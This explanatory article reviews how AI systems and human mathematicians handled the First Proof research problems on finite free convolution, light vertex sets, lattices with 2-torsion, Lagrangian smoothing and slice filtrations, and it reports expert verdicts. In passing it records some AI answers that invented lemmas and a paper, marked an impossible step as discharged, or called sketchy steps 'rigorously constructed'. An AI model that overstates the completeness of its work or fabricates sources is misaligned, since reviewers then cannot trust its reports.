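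### Why GPT-5.2 Pro's attempt could not succeed

That answer came from GPT-5.2 Pro, which tried to copy Nelson Blachman's 1965 proof of Stam's inequality. Blachman showed that the score of X + Y at a value z is the average score of X over all the cases in which X + Y = z. The same is true of Y. Squaring an average gives at most the average of the squares, which leads to

(a + b)² I(X + Y) ≤ a² I(X) + b² I(Y)

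for any numbers a and b. Choosing a = 1/I(X) and b = 1/I(Y) turns this into Stam's inequality.

Blachman's averages need a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each possible pair of values of X and Y. The roots of p and q have no such distribution, because the convolution does not come from adding a random root of p to a random root of q. Finding a substitute is the main difficulty of the problem.

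GPT-5.2 Pro looked for one in random matrices. If A and B are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are the roots of p and q, then r = p ⊞ q is the average characteristic polynomial of A plus a randomly rotated copy of B. The model collected some facts about r far from its roots. It then wrongly claimed that Φ(r) could be computed from the residues of (r′/r)′ at the roots of r. A function's residue at λ is the coefficient of 1/(x − λ) in its expansion near λ. Since (r′/r)′ is a derivative, its residues are all zero and contain no information about Φ.

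The proof would fail even if that step were repaired. In the comments by Abouzaid and colleagues, Srivastava points out that the argument uses only the score of r, although the inequality compares it with the scores of p and q. The argument also doesn't use the fact that the convolution keeps roots real. Any proof has to use this, because the inequality is false for arbitrary polynomials.

### The human proof

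Srivastava and his co-authors Jorge Garza-Vargas and Zachary Stier also followed Blachman, but they replaced his averages with derivatives. Their proof has four steps.

1. They let the roots of p move under a version of the heat equation. Each root then starts to move at a speed equal to its score. For example, x² − 1 becomes x² − 1 − t after time t. Its positive root, √(1 + t), starts moving at speed 1/2, which is the score 1/(1 − (−1)).
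2. Running this flow on p for time at and on q for time bt has the same effect on p ⊞ q as running it for time (a + b)t. So if J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the roots of p ⊞ q respond to small movements of the roots of p and q, then J turns a times the scores of p, together with b times the scores of q, into a + b times the scores of p ⊞ q.
3. They show that J never increases total squared length, as long as the movements leave the average roots of p and q unchanged. Scores have this property because the forces cancel in pairs.
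4. It follows that (a + b)² Φ(p ⊞ q) ≤ a² Φ(p) + b² Φ(q), and Blachman's choice of a and b completes the proof.

The third step takes the most work. The variance of the roots of p ⊞ q is the sum of the variances for p and q. When the roots of p and q move in straight lines, differentiating this identity twice shows that the squared length of their movement equals the squared length of the resulting movement in p ⊞ q, plus a term for the curvature of its roots' paths. A 2001 theorem of Bauschke and colleagues implies that the curvature term is never negative. The theorem is about hyperbolic polynomials, which extend the idea of having only real roots to several variables. It applies here because the convolution of two polynomials with only real roots also has only real roots.

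### OpenAI's proof

The proof in OpenAI's document of 13 February avoids both the heat flow and hyperbolic polynomials. It works with the n − 1 critical points of p, where the graph has a peak or a dip between two neighbouring roots. The model assigned each critical point ν the number

w = −n p(ν)/p″(ν)

This is n times the height of the peak (or depth of the dip) divided by its curvature, and it is always positive. The proof first shows that

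Φ(p) = (n/4) Σ 1/w

In the degree 2 example, x² − 1 has one critical point, at 0, where w = 1. The formula correctly gives Φ = 1/2. The value of w is 4 for x² − 4 and 5 for x² − 5, so in this case the values of w add (1 + 4 = 5), as the squared gaps do.

In higher degrees, each w for p ⊞ q is a weighted average of the values for p plus a weighted average of the values for q. The weights form two tables with no negative entries, in which every row and column adds to 1. Averaging this way cannot increase the sum of the reciprocals. A final optimization, much like Blachman's, combines the contributions of p and q and gives the inequality.

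The hardest part is to show that no weight is negative. This step uses the fact that the convolution keeps roots real, which the model proved again by induction instead of citing Walsh. The induction uses the weights in each degree to obtain real roots in the next.

Garza-Vargas and colleagues write that they read this proof and believe it is correct, though they did not check every line. They call it "significantly different from ours". They also report that Archon, an AI system that translates proofs into Lean, has formalized it, which is stronger evidence that the proof is correct than a partial reading.

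The human authors also found that J splits into two tables whose rows and columns each add up to 1, although their proof does not need them. Their tables act on the roots, while OpenAI's act on values at the critical points.

OpenAI's proof is almost self-contained and more elementary than the human proof, which is part of a larger theory. The human mathematicians used the same methods to prove a related inequality for entropy that Aurelien Gribinski had conjectured in 2019. By letting the degree grow without limit, they also obtained new proofs of several theorems in free probability, the study of random quantities that do not commute. They used AI only to write an app that visualizes some of the shapes involved.

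In follow-up work, Hashemi and Hyun (2026) proved in *When Finite Free Curves Split* that when both polynomials have distinct roots, only Hermite polynomials, up to shifting and rescaling, give equality. Garza-Vargas and colleagues proved the same result independently and added it to their paper in July. This result explains the quadratic case, because every quadratic with two different real roots is a shifted and rescaled copy of the Hermite polynomial x² − 1.

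*Spectral Structure in Finite Free Information Inequalities and p-Stam Phase Transitions* (2026), from a project that began with First Proof, replaces the squares in Φ with other powers. It conjectures that the inequality holds for powers above 1 and up to 2, and reports counterexamples for every larger power tested.

### Problem 6: light sets in a graph

Daniel Spielman's problem is about graphs, which are networks of points, called vertices, joined by edges. Give every vertex v a number x<sub>v</sub>. For each edge, square the difference between the numbers at its two ends, and add up the results. The Laplacian L is the matrix that produces this total:

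xᵀLx = Σ<sub>edges uv</sub> (x<sub>u</sub> − x<sub>v</sub>)²

For a set S of vertices, L<sub>S</sub> is the corresponding matrix for only the edges with both ends in S. The set is ε-light if the edges inside it account for at most a fraction ε of the total, whatever numbers one assigns to the vertices. In matrix terms, εL − L<sub>S</sub> is positive semidefinite. A set with no internal edges is ε-light for every ε.

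Spielman asked whether there is a single constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph with n vertices has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

In the complete graph, where every vertex is joined to every other, let S be a set of k vertices, with k at least 2. If the numbers on the vertices add up to zero on S and are zero elsewhere, the total over all edges is n times the sum of their squares, and the edges inside S contribute k times that sum. So S can be light only if k/n is at most ε. No other choice of numbers gives the edges inside S a larger share, so S is light exactly when it has at most εn vertices. With 100 vertices and ε = 0.1, for example, the largest light sets have 10 vertices. In general, then, one can't hope for more than a light set of size proportional to εn.

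The other example is a graph made of n/2 separate edges. If S contains both ends of an edge, assigning 1 to one end and 0 to every other vertex makes that edge account for the whole total, so S is not light for any ε below 1. A light set can therefore contain at most one end of each edge, which limits it to n/2 vertices. Letting ε approach 1 shows that c is at most 1/2. GPT-5.2 Pro found the same upper bound in the organizers' tests but could not solve the problem.

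### Why single edges are not enough

The leverage score of an edge is the largest share of the total that the edge alone can account for. An edge whose leverage score exceeds ε cannot lie inside an ε-light set. Every edge has leverage score 1 in the graph of separate edges and 2/n in the complete graph.

These heavy edges are fairly easy to avoid. The leverage scores of all the edges add up to less than n, so fewer than n/ε edges have a score above ε. A graph with so few edges always has a set of at least εn/3 vertices with no edge between them, which gives a set of about the right size that contains no heavy edges.

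A proof has to control the combined effect of all the edges inside the set, because many weak edges can together rule a set out. In the complete graph with 100 vertices, for example, no edge has a leverage score above 0.02, so at ε = 0.1 there are no heavy edges to avoid, but a set of 11 vertices is already too large.

### The barrier method

One can rescale the matrices so that S is ε-light exactly when the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled L<sub>S</sub> is at most ε. A natural strategy is to build S one vertex at a time and keep this eigenvalue small. However, the largest eigenvalue alone is a poor guide, because many other eigenvalues may be nearly as large and about to grow.

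Batson, Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers*, had solved a similar difficulty when they showed how to approximate a graph by one with far fewer edges. They placed a barrier u above the eigenvalues λ<sub>i</sub> and tracked the potential

Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/(u − λ<sub>i</sub>)

They describe this as the total force with which the barrier repels the eigenvalues. It becomes infinite if any eigenvalue reaches the barrier, and rises when many eigenvalues come close. At each step, they moved the barrier up by a fixed amount and showed that they could choose what to add next without increasing the potential. No eigenvalue can then cross the barrier, so the barrier's final position is a limit on all of them.

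Two of the three inventors of this method wrote the two problems in this section. Spielman's answer to Problem 6 is yes, with c = 1/42, and he proves it with a barrier argument.

### Spielman's proof

For a graph with 4,200 vertices and ε = 0.1, Spielman's proof works as follows.

1. The set S starts with a single vertex, and the barrier starts at ε/2 = 0.05.
2. Each step adds one vertex and raises the barrier by 21/n = 0.005.
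3. After εn/42 = 10 steps the barrier is at 0.1, which is ε. All the eigenvalues are below it, so the set, which now has 11 vertices, is light.

At each step, the proof has to show that a suitable vertex exists. This required two changes to the original method. A small set of vertices produces a matrix with few nonzero eigenvalues, so Spielman's potential counts only the ten largest and starts at 10/0.05 = 200. Counting all 4,200 would have made it start at 84,000, too high for the rest of the argument to work.

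He also tracked the total leverage of the edges between S and the other vertices, because those edges may end up inside S later. More than half of the remaining vertices raise this total by at most 4, and at least half of the remaining vertices keep the potential at or below 200, so at least one vertex does both. The proof adds one such vertex to S.

Spielman had proved this lemma while working on a 2015 paper about solving systems of equations. He and his co-authors left it out because they did not need it for their main results.

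### OpenAI's proof of Problem 6

OpenAI's proof also uses a barrier, but it constructs many sets at once. It assigns colours to a fixed share of the vertices, using a number of colours proportional to 1/ε. Each step chooses an uncoloured vertex and a colour for it. The barrier controls the edges whose two ends have the same colour. At the end, the vertices of each colour form an ε-light set, and the largest of these sets has at least εn/256 vertices.

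The colours replace Spielman's two changes. An edge between a coloured vertex and an uncoloured one matters only if the uncoloured vertex then gets the same colour. With many colours available, a typical choice therefore adds very little to the eigenvalues. The proof can use the ordinary potential with all the eigenvalues, without tracking leverage.

OpenAI's constant is about six times smaller than Spielman's, but the problem required only some constant above zero. The constant's size is also a poor measure of the argument's quality, because better parameters alone soon raised it to 1/20 in *Milking the pages 31–34 proof for First Proof Q6* (2026), a note on Ingo Althöfer's website. *Light Sets of Vertices with an Improved Universal Constant* (2026), a note written by ChatGPT 5.2, made the same kind of change to Spielman's proof but barely increased its constant.

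| Proof | Constant | As a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original proof | 1/256 | 0.004 |
| Spielman's original proof | 1/42 | 0.024 |
| Spielman's proof with new parameters | 5/206 | 0.024 |
| OpenAI's proof with new parameters | 1/20 | 0.050 |
| Althöfer's later improvement | 3/40 | 0.075 |
| Upper limit, from the graph of separate edges | 1/2 | 0.500 |

Archon has formalized OpenAI's original proof in Lean. According to frenzymath's *Archon-FirstProof-problem6-augmentation*, Archon then formalized Althöfer's two improved versions, at a total cost of about $50. Spielman's proof is slightly more general, because it allows edges to have different weights.

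Shengtong Zhang and Wilson Lin at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, also produced a solution to Problem 6.

### The prompt that named the method

For its solution, OpenAI prompted the model to try a barrier argument of the kind Batson, Spielman and Srivastava invented. This is much more specific help than asking a model to check its work. Spielman's proof uses the same method, so the prompt pointed the model towards the central idea of the official solution several days before anyone outside the organizers could read it.

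OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the idea came from the model's earlier attempts. By his account, nobody at OpenAI supplied a new mathematical idea.

Daniel Litt objected that the solution still fails the organizers' standard for autonomy. People at OpenAI, not the model, judged that the barrier method deserved another try.

The hint may not have been hard to find, since a specialist who saw a question about eigenvalues of Laplacians with Spielman's name on it would probably think of barriers early on. It also left much of the proof to work out, because the original method selects edges and can reweight them, while Problem 6 requires selecting vertices, and each new vertex brings in all the edges joining it to the set at once. The model solved this differently from Spielman and, with better parameters, obtained a larger light set.

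Litt also thought a hint of this kind could be automated. A harness could collect the strategies from a model's failed attempts and assign each one to a fresh attempt. If it had tried the barrier method that way, the same proof would have counted as autonomous. This would have taken more computation, because the harness would also have had to try the strategies that OpenAI's researchers could dismiss at a glance.

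Litt's two points are compatible. The proof is good evidence that OpenAI's model could carry out a difficult argument once it had the right method, but weaker evidence that the model could have settled on that method without help.

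## Problem 7: a question from a published book

Most of the ten problems were lemmas that few people besides their authors had considered, but Problem 7 had been in print as an open problem since 2023. It comes from Shmuel Weinberger's *Variations on a Theme of Borel*, a book about the Borel conjecture. In a draft of the book, Weinberger (2019) calls the conjecture a central problem in topology. Aletheia B was the only one of the main systems to solve Problem 7.

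### The question

A Lie group is a group whose elements vary smoothly, such as the rotations of a sphere. Problem 7 is about real semisimple Lie groups. One of the simplest is the group of distance-preserving motions of the hyperbolic plane. Each of these groups acts on a space H that one can shrink to a point. In this example, H is the hyperbolic plane. A uniform lattice Γ is a subgroup that resembles the symmetries of a repeating pattern of bounded tiles. It contains 2-torsion if some symmetry, such as a half-turn, moves points but returns them all to where they started when applied twice.

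A closed manifold is a space of finite extent with no edge, like the surface of a doughnut. Its fundamental group records the loops that cannot shrink to a point. Unrolling those loops gives the universal cover, which for the doughnut's surface is an infinite plane. The fundamental group acts freely on the universal cover, meaning every element except the identity moves every point.

Weinberger asked whether a uniform lattice with 2-torsion can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the rational homology of a point. Homology counts holes, and rational homology leaves out any hole that vanishes when multiplied by some positive whole number. For example, gluing a solid ball to a sphere so that the ball's surface wraps twice around the sphere leaves a hole that vanishes when doubled, so the resulting space has the rational homology of a point. Avramidi (2015)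 gives an equivalent condition, that every element of the manifold's higher homotopy groups, which describe the ways of mapping spheres into it, has finite order.

If Γ has no torsion, the answer is yes. Only elements of finite order can fix a point of H, so Γ acts freely on H. Dividing H by Γ then gives a closed manifold with fundamental group Γ, and its universal cover is H, which has no holes at all.

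A half-turn prevents this because it fixes its centre. Γ must therefore act on a different space, where the half-turn moves every point. A classical theorem of P. A. Smith rules out any finite-dimensional space with no holes, so the new space must have holes that rational homology does not detect.

The answer to Weinberger's question is no. His student Jim Fowler proved this in his doctoral thesis for lattices with odd torsion, and Sylvain Cappell, Weinberger and M. Yan then settled the case of 2-torsion.

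### The two false steps

A short argument seems to give the same answer. The Lefschetz number of a map is computed from how the map acts on homology. If a map on a finite complex, a space built from finitely many simple pieces, has a nonzero Lefschetz number, it must have a fixed point. By Poincaré duality, a symmetry between the holes of different dimensions in a manifold, the Lefschetz number of the order-two element is 1 or −1. The element would then have a fixed point, but it is supposed to act freely.

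However, the rule about fixed points fails on the universal cover, which is infinite. Public models used it there anyway in the organizers' tests. In the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published, Weinberger gives a counterexample. Sliding a line along itself fixes no point, yet the Lefschetz number in the models' sense is −1. This value comes from compactly supported cohomology, which is related to homology and suited to infinite spaces. The line has a single class there, in dimension 1. Sliding leaves this class unchanged, and it counts negatively because its dimension is odd.

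Other attempts used the Euler characteristic, which for a finite complex is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional ones. A double cover has two copies of every cell, so its Euler characteristic is twice that of the space it covers. For example, the sphere has Euler characteristic 2 and is a double cover of the projective plane, which has Euler characteristic 1. If this doubling rule held for infinite spaces, it would finish the proof, because the universal cover has a compactly supported Euler characteristic of 1 or −1, and its quotient by the order-two element would need half that value, which is not an integer.

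One can still define the Euler characteristic of an infinite complex if its rational homology is finite, but the doubling rule no longer holds. Weinberger's counterexample takes four steps:

1. Attach infinitely many spheres to a projective plane at one point. The double cover is a central sphere with infinitely many spheres attached at each of two opposite points.
2. The symmetry of the double cover swaps the attached spheres in pairs and turns the central sphere inside out.
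3. Glue in solid balls, also in swapped pairs, until rational homology detects no more holes. The central sphere has no partner, but the infinite supply of attached spheres can absorb one more, just as infinity plus one is still infinity.
4. The double cover and the space below now both have the rational homology of a point, so both have Euler characteristic 1. The doubling rule would require 1 to equal 2.

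### Why finiteness and duality are not enough

The public models' proofs used only the facts that the supposed manifold has the form of a finite complex and satisfies Poincaré duality. Weinberger observed that no such proof can work, because some spaces have both properties, a lattice with torsion as their fundamental group, and a universal cover of the required kind.

They come from a theorem in Fowler's *Finiteness properties for some rational Poincaré duality groups* (2012). Here Γ has a torsion-free subgroup π of finite index. Dividing H by π gives a closed manifold M, and a finite group of remaining symmetries acts on M. Each nontrivial subgroup of this finite group fixes a set of points in M, possibly empty. If every connected piece of every such set has Euler characteristic zero, then Γ is the fundamental group of a finite complex whose universal cover has the rational homology of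 a point.

A lattice in the hyperbolic plane that contains a half-turn fails this test, because the half-turn fixes isolated points and each has Euler characteristic 1. Fowler also shows that the total for each single symmetry must be zero, so finiteness alone rules out a suitable complex for such a lattice, and therefore a suitable manifold.

It is easy to build a lattice that passes, though. Weinberger takes the product of Γ with the fundamental group of a closed hyperbolic 3-manifold. This product is again a uniform lattice with 2-torsion, in a larger Lie group, and the 3-manifold becomes a factor of every fixed set. Euler characteristics multiply in products, and a closed 3-manifold has Euler characteristic zero, so every fixed set now has Euler characteristic zero. The resulting finite complex also satisfies rational Poincaré duality. A proof based only on finiteness and duality would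 wrongly rule out this complex, so a correct proof has to use something that holds for manifolds but not for all such complexes.

*A First Proof Sprint* (2026), by contrast, wrongly answered yes. It uses Fowler's theorem to get a finite complex, then claims to turn it into a closed manifold by surgery, a standard technique for cutting and rebuilding spaces. A status note describes the surgery step as "treated as discharged in this branch". The step cannot be correct, because no such manifold exists.

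### The human proof

Cappell, Weinberger and Yan first reduce the problem to the case where Γ consists of π and one extra symmetry of order two, which acts on M and fixes some points. They then suppose a closed manifold X of the forbidden kind exists. Its double cover Y has fundamental group π, and the extra symmetry acts freely on Y. There is a map from Y to M that matches their fundamental groups, and its degree D is the number of times it wraps Y around M.

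The contradiction comes from comparing the homology classes that Y and M represent.

1. **The classes agree up to sign.** Y and M each have a symmetric signature, an invariant built from a form that records how their holes intersect. Over the real numbers, the form for Y is D times the form for M. Rescaling removes everything from D except its sign, just as replacing x by x/√5 turns 5x² into x². The signatures therefore agree up to sign. By the Novikov conjecture, which is a theorem for groups like π, the classes of Y and M must agree up to sign too, so D is 1 or −1.
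2. **The classes differ modulo 2.** Inside Γ, the class of Y is twice the class of X, because Y covers X twice. Modulo 2 it is zero. The class of M is not zero modulo 2, because the extra symmetry has fixed points on M. The proof of this step uses an argument from a 1987 paper by Weinberger.

Circles illustrate the second step. Rotating a circle by half a turn moves every point, and dividing by this rotation gives a circle half as long. The original circle wraps around the shorter one twice, which is zero modulo 2. Reflecting a circle instead fixes two points. On the unrolled line, reflecting in one fixed point and then in the next shifts the line by the length of the circle. One trip around the circle therefore uses each reflection once, which is not zero modulo 2.

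Only the first step requires a manifold. A finite complex with Poincaré duality also has a symmetric signature, but the signature need not determine its homology class in this way.

### Aletheia's two answers

Feng and colleagues found that both of Aletheia A's arguments rely on the claim that a manifold with a free symmetry of order two has an even Euler characteristic. This claim applies the doubling rule where the finiteness it requires is not guaranteed. In the first argument, Aletheia A calculated the same Lefschetz number in two ways. Duality correctly gave 1 or −1, but the doubling rule gave 0, and Aletheia A took the mismatch as proof that the manifold could not exist.

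Aletheia B used the same overall strategy as the human proof, which was not yet public. It used the same rescaling trick and a 1988 theorem of Gennadi Kasparov on the Novikov conjecture to show that D must be 1 or −1. It then proved that D must be even using equivariant cohomology, a version of cohomology that takes the symmetry into account. If D were odd, the equivariant cohomology of M modulo 2 would embed in that of Y. A localization theorem reduces both, after a suitable algebraic change, to the cohomology of their fixed points. M has fixed points and Y has none, so the result is nonzero for M and zero for Y, which makes the embedding impossible.

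All three experts accepted this proof. DeepMind's team printed only one correction with it, to the name of the localization theorem, which they credited to a 1988 paper by Dwyer and Wilkerson. Of the first-batch results, this one comes closest to an AI system solving an open problem, although Weinberger and his co-authors had solved it first.

Problem 7 took Aletheia far more computation than any other problem, and solutions to it were also hard for people to judge. Daniel Litt reported that DeepMind's mathematicians initially judged one solution incorrect. This was presumably Aletheia B's, which they had guessed at the deadline was wrong.

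### Testing a proof checker on both answers

Yifeng Sun used the two answers in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the June 2026 test of automated proof checkers. Sun's agent writes out small steps and, for each one, lists separately what the step takes from the proof itself, outside sources and routine background knowledge.

The agent can mark a step as flawed only after naming a false statement or an invalid inference and confirming the flaw on a second look. A step that it can neither verify nor refute stays open. The agent accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and rejects it after five consecutive rounds without progress.

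The three simpler checkers that Sun used for comparison all accepted Aletheia A's false proof repeatedly. It was the only invalid proof that the sentence-by-sentence checker missed. The doubling rule looks like a textbook fact, and counterexamples are hard to find online. Sun's agent rejected the proof in all three runs.

But the agent also failed to accept Aletheia B's correct proof in all three runs. It objected that the proof calls Γ linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices, without giving a reason. The proof needs linearity for Selberg's lemma, which guarantees a torsion-free subgroup of finite index. Some semisimple Lie groups are not linear under the general definition, but specialists in this area usually assume that they are. Cappell, Weinberger and Yan also pass to a torsion-free subgroup of finite index without comment. It was therefore reasonable for the agent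 to ask for clarification, but the missing explanation was a poor reason to reject the proof.

In the main test, the agent's verdict did not distinguish the correct proof from the false one. Sun's paper is inconsistent about how the simpler checkers handled Aletheia B's proof. It describes the standard checker as overlooking the missing assumption, but also lists the proof among those the simpler checkers wrongly rejected.

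The agent rejected the proof in nine out of ten runs when given the shortened version of Aletheia A's text with linearity stated. It picked out the right step but did not properly explain why the doubling rule was false. It objected that the rule contradicted facts already established in the proof, but a proof by contradiction is supposed to reach a contradiction.

Sun gave the agent the linearity assumption and a sketch of a reference solution when it checked Aletheia B's proof, and it verified every step. It raised two mistaken objections and withdrew both. One was based on a published formula that seemed to contradict the proof but was about a different construction. The agent also split the hardest part, the link between signatures and homology classes, into two smaller claims and found support for each. This shows that the agent could follow advanced mathematics once it had the missing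 assumption and a guide to the solution. A referee checking a proof of an open problem would have no reference solution to give the agent.

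## Problems 5 and 8: when is a proof complete enough?

Seven experts read Aletheia B's proof for Problem 8 and none reported an error, but two refused to accept it. On Problem 5, reviewers rejected Aletheia B's answer without checking its mathematics because it started from an outdated definition. Both verdicts depended more on what a written proof has to contain than on whether the mathematics was true.

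### Problem 8: surfaces whose shadows cancel

Mohammed Abouzaid's problem is set in four-dimensional space, with coordinates x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>2</sub>. Any patch of a surface in this space casts one shadow on the x<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub>-plane and another on the x<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub>-plane. Each shadow has a signed area, which is negative if the projection flips the patch over. A surface is Lagrangian if the two signed areas cancel for every patch. Symplectic geometry, the field that studies this kind of area, grew out of mechanics, where each x is a position and each y a momentum.

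The easiest examples are products, which pair every point of a curve in the first plane with every point of a curve in the second. Both shadows of the resulting surface are curves, so they have no area. Alfieri and Novak (2026), in *Research Report*, discuss the product of two polygons. The product of two squares has 16 flat faces and the overall shape of a doughnut's surface. Two sides meet at each corner of a square, so 2 × 2 = 4 faces meet at each vertex of the product.

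Abouzaid asked whether every surface made of flat Lagrangian pieces, with exactly four faces at every vertex, can be smoothed. A smoothing is a family of smooth Lagrangian surfaces that approach the original and are related to one another by Hamiltonian motions. In a plane, where every curve is Lagrangian, a Hamiltonian motion of a closed curve keeps the area inside it constant. Rounding the corners of a unit square with quarter circles of radius 0.1 removes an area of about 0.0086, so the sides have to bulge slightly to compensate. The product of two square outlines is a surface of the kind Abouzaid asked about, and rounding both squares in this way smooths it.

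The answer to Problem 8 is yes, for every such surface. The natural way to prove this is to smooth the surface near each vertex and then join the smoothed pieces along the edges.

### The vertices are easy

Let a, b, c and d be the directions of the four edges at a vertex, in order. Neighbouring edges lie on a common face, so the signed area of the parallelogram they span is zero. Only the opposite pairs, a with c and b with d, can span a nonzero area. If the four directions fill all four dimensions, both pairs must span a nonzero area, because a direction that spanned zero area with all the others would have to be zero. So a and c span one plane, b and d span another, and the surface near the vertex is the product of an L-shaped corner in each plane. Rounding the two corners smooths the surface. With five faces, each edge would have two non-neighbours and the argument would fail.

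The best two answers in the organizers' tests used essentially this argument, as did Aletheia B and Abouzaid himself.

Alfieri and Novak instead began by smoothing the edges. From 8 to 13 February, one team at the University of Georgia explored the problem with ChatGPT 5.2 while a second team criticized the results. None of them specialized in this area. They rejected ChatGPT's argument for smoothing the edges as nonsense, wrote their own, and concluded that any real obstruction had to be at the vertices. ChatGPT repeatedly proposed an obstruction that turned out to be zero in every case. It also mentioned another, the Maslov index, which the teams had no time to calculate. Abouzaid's argument shows that no obstruction exists at a vertex with four faces, so the step they left open was the easy one. Alfieri and Novak wrote that filling the gaps in their proof "marks the line between rigorous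 mathematics and science fiction".

### Joining the pieces

An edge runs between two vertices, and each vertex has its own coordinates in which it looks like a product of two corners. The two sets of coordinates may not agree along the edge, so rounding the edge from each end may produce shapes that don't match.

In the organizers' tests, the public models went wrong at this point. The answer to the prompt that allowed searching included the claim that one can choose neighbourhoods of the edges that do not overlap those of the vertices, which is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. In the other answer, the model smoothed the vertices first, which changed the surface near the edges, and then applied a method for edges that works only on the original shape.

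Repairing either answer requires computing the changes of coordinates. Abouzaid wanted a proof that experts could extend to other spaces and higher dimensions. He wrote in his comments with colleagues that those computations would become "extremely burdensome" there. His solution avoids most of them by replacing surfaces with functions.

A single corner in a plane shows how this works. An L-shape turned by 45 degrees becomes the graph of |x|, which is the slope of the function x|x|/2. To round the corner, one replaces that function with a smooth one whose slope is √(x² + ε²). The graph of the new slope is a smooth curve that stays within ε of the original. In four dimensions, the function has two variables and so two slopes at each point. Plotting them always gives a Lagrangian surface, so there is no need to check again that the surface is Lagrangian.

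Joining two roundings is now a matter of averaging. If F gives the rounding from one end of an edge and G the rounding from the other, one uses

ρF + (1 − ρ)G

where the weight ρ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 along the edge. The average of two smooth functions is smooth, and it stays close to the original because F and G barely differ. The area condition also takes care of itself, since a Hamiltonian motion always connects two surfaces that come from functions in this way.

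The remaining step is to choose how to "turn" the surface at each point so that it becomes a graph. The choices at the two ends of an edge may differ, but Abouzaid proves that the allowed choices along an edge form a contractible space, so one can always deform one choice into another through allowed choices. This argument replaces the calculation that the public models had skipped.

### Seven opinions of one proof

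Aletheia B took the more direct route. Rounding the vertices gives each edge a curved profile at either end, and each profile encloses zero net area with the original corner. An area-preserving motion of the plane therefore carries one profile to the other. The proof applies this motion gradually along the edge and shifts the surface slightly in the remaining direction to keep it Lagrangian. Finally, it shrinks all the roundings towards the original surface and argues that the resulting family of surfaces is a Hamiltonian isotopy.

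Three outside specialists in symplectic geometry approved the proof before the deadline. A mathematician inside Google then expressed reservations, so DeepMind's team asked more people. Feng and colleagues report the final count:

| | Accepted the proof | Found it incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in symplectic geometry | 3 | 1 |
| Mathematicians in neighbouring fields | 2 | 1 |

If the first three specialists kept to their verdicts, the only specialist whom the team consulted afterwards was the one who objected.

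DeepMind's team counted a proof as correct if it was "publishable after minor revisions, within the established range of the peer review process". Most of the seven found parts of the last two steps vague or sketchy and thought the proof needed revision before publication. They disagreed only about whether the necessary revisions were minor. One who accepted the proof wrote that it was not perfect but that it was "reasonable to count it as a correct proof". One who did not accept it called the joining step "the shakiest part" and thought it fair to ask for more detail there. An expert's summary of the argument describes the explanation of the final area condition as "sketchy to say the least".

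The proof's style makes its less detailed parts harder to notice. Aletheia B described the edge and vertex pieces as "flawlessly merging" where they meet, and it called every modification "rigorously constructed" in the same paragraph as the sketchy explanation.

Aletheia A's answer to the same problem shows that experts can approve a proof too quickly. All three experts judged it correct before the deadline. On a closer look, one of them found "some gaps, arguably errors" and another thought it fell slightly short of correct. The team downgraded it to "inadequate".

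OpenAI also answered yes to Problem 8 but never listed that proof among those it thought likely to be correct. It gave no verdict on the proof in its 20 February update.

### Problem 5: a definition and a theorem

Topologists often cut a complicated object into layers, usually by dimension, and study each layer separately. A slice filtration does this for G-spectra, which are roughly stabilized versions of spaces with a finite group G of symmetries. Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel used one in a 2016 paper on the Kervaire invariant problem, a long-standing question about high-dimensional manifolds.

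The layers are built from spheres whose coordinates the group G permutes. If G has two elements, for example, one such sphere is two-dimensional, and G swaps its two coordinates. The points with equal coordinates stay fixed, and they form a circle.

Andrew Blumberg's problem adds a rule, called a transfer system, that allows some permutations and forbids others. He asked solvers to define a slice filtration for any such rule, then state and prove a test for how high in the filtration an object lies. The test had to use only the object's geometric fixed points, which are the parts that G and its subgroups leave fixed.

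In the solution by Blumberg, Hill and Tyler Lawson, one first finds, for each subgroup H, the size m of the largest single orbit that the rule allows. An orbit is a set of coordinates that H moves among one another. An object is at level n or higher exactly when every subgroup satisfies

m × (the dimension at which the part fixed by H begins) ≥ n

For the sphere with swapped coordinates, the trivial subgroup has m = 1 and fixes everything, so the product is 1 × 2 = 2. The whole group fixes only the circle. If the rule allows the swap, the whole group has m = 2 and the product is again 2, so the sphere is at level 2. If the rule forbids the swap, m = 1 and the product is 1, so the sphere is at level 1.

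One direction of the proof is mostly counting. If no orbit has more than m coordinates, then n coordinates form at least n/m orbits, and the fixed part has one dimension for each orbit. For the converse, the proof splits the object into a part that smaller subgroups detect and a part that only the whole group detects, and works up from the smaller groups. An earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall has the same outline for the case where the rule allows everything.

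### The attempts on Problem 5

Both public models had that paper to follow, and their best answers gave essentially the right definition and theorem, but the proofs were less sound. Blumberg commented that GPT-5.2 Pro's answer moved to a more restricted setting without all the conditions this requires, and that it used Hill and Yarnall's term "geometric objects" without defining it. Gemini's argument for the converse was more of a sketch. Some of the other runs invented lemmas, and in one case a whole paper, and also made seriously false statements.

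OpenAI's attempt is about seven pages long and stayed on the company's revised list of five likely successes. The company cited feedback from experts but did not say how many had read this proof or what they thought of it.

All the experts DeepMind consulted accepted Aletheia A's answer, which they judged after Aletheia's final check had rewritten it. As with Problem 2, Feng and colleagues give the number of experts as four in a table and three in the text. The answer's theorem is the same as Blumberg's, and its proof follows the same plan.

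The experts also pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Aletheia B used what Feng and colleagues call an archaic meaning of "slice filtration", probably the original definition, which also includes certain spheres of one dimension lower. Aletheia A explicitly adapted the newer "regular" version. Reviewers classified Aletheia B's answer as a misinterpretation and did not check the proof, which may be a correct proof of a theorem that Blumberg did not ask for.

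Blumberg's wording could also be misread. He asked for "the slice filtration on the G-equivariant stable category adapted to" the rule, where "adapted to" describes the filtration but could be taken to describe the category. GPT-5.2 Pro may have read it that way, which would explain the more restricted setting.

### Strict and lenient readers

A few more pages might have settled the argument over Problem 8, but they would not have helped Aletheia B on Problem 5, where the question needed to be clearer. Although the reviewers could reasonably expect a solver to know current usage, misreading an ambiguous question is weak evidence that a system cannot prove theorems.

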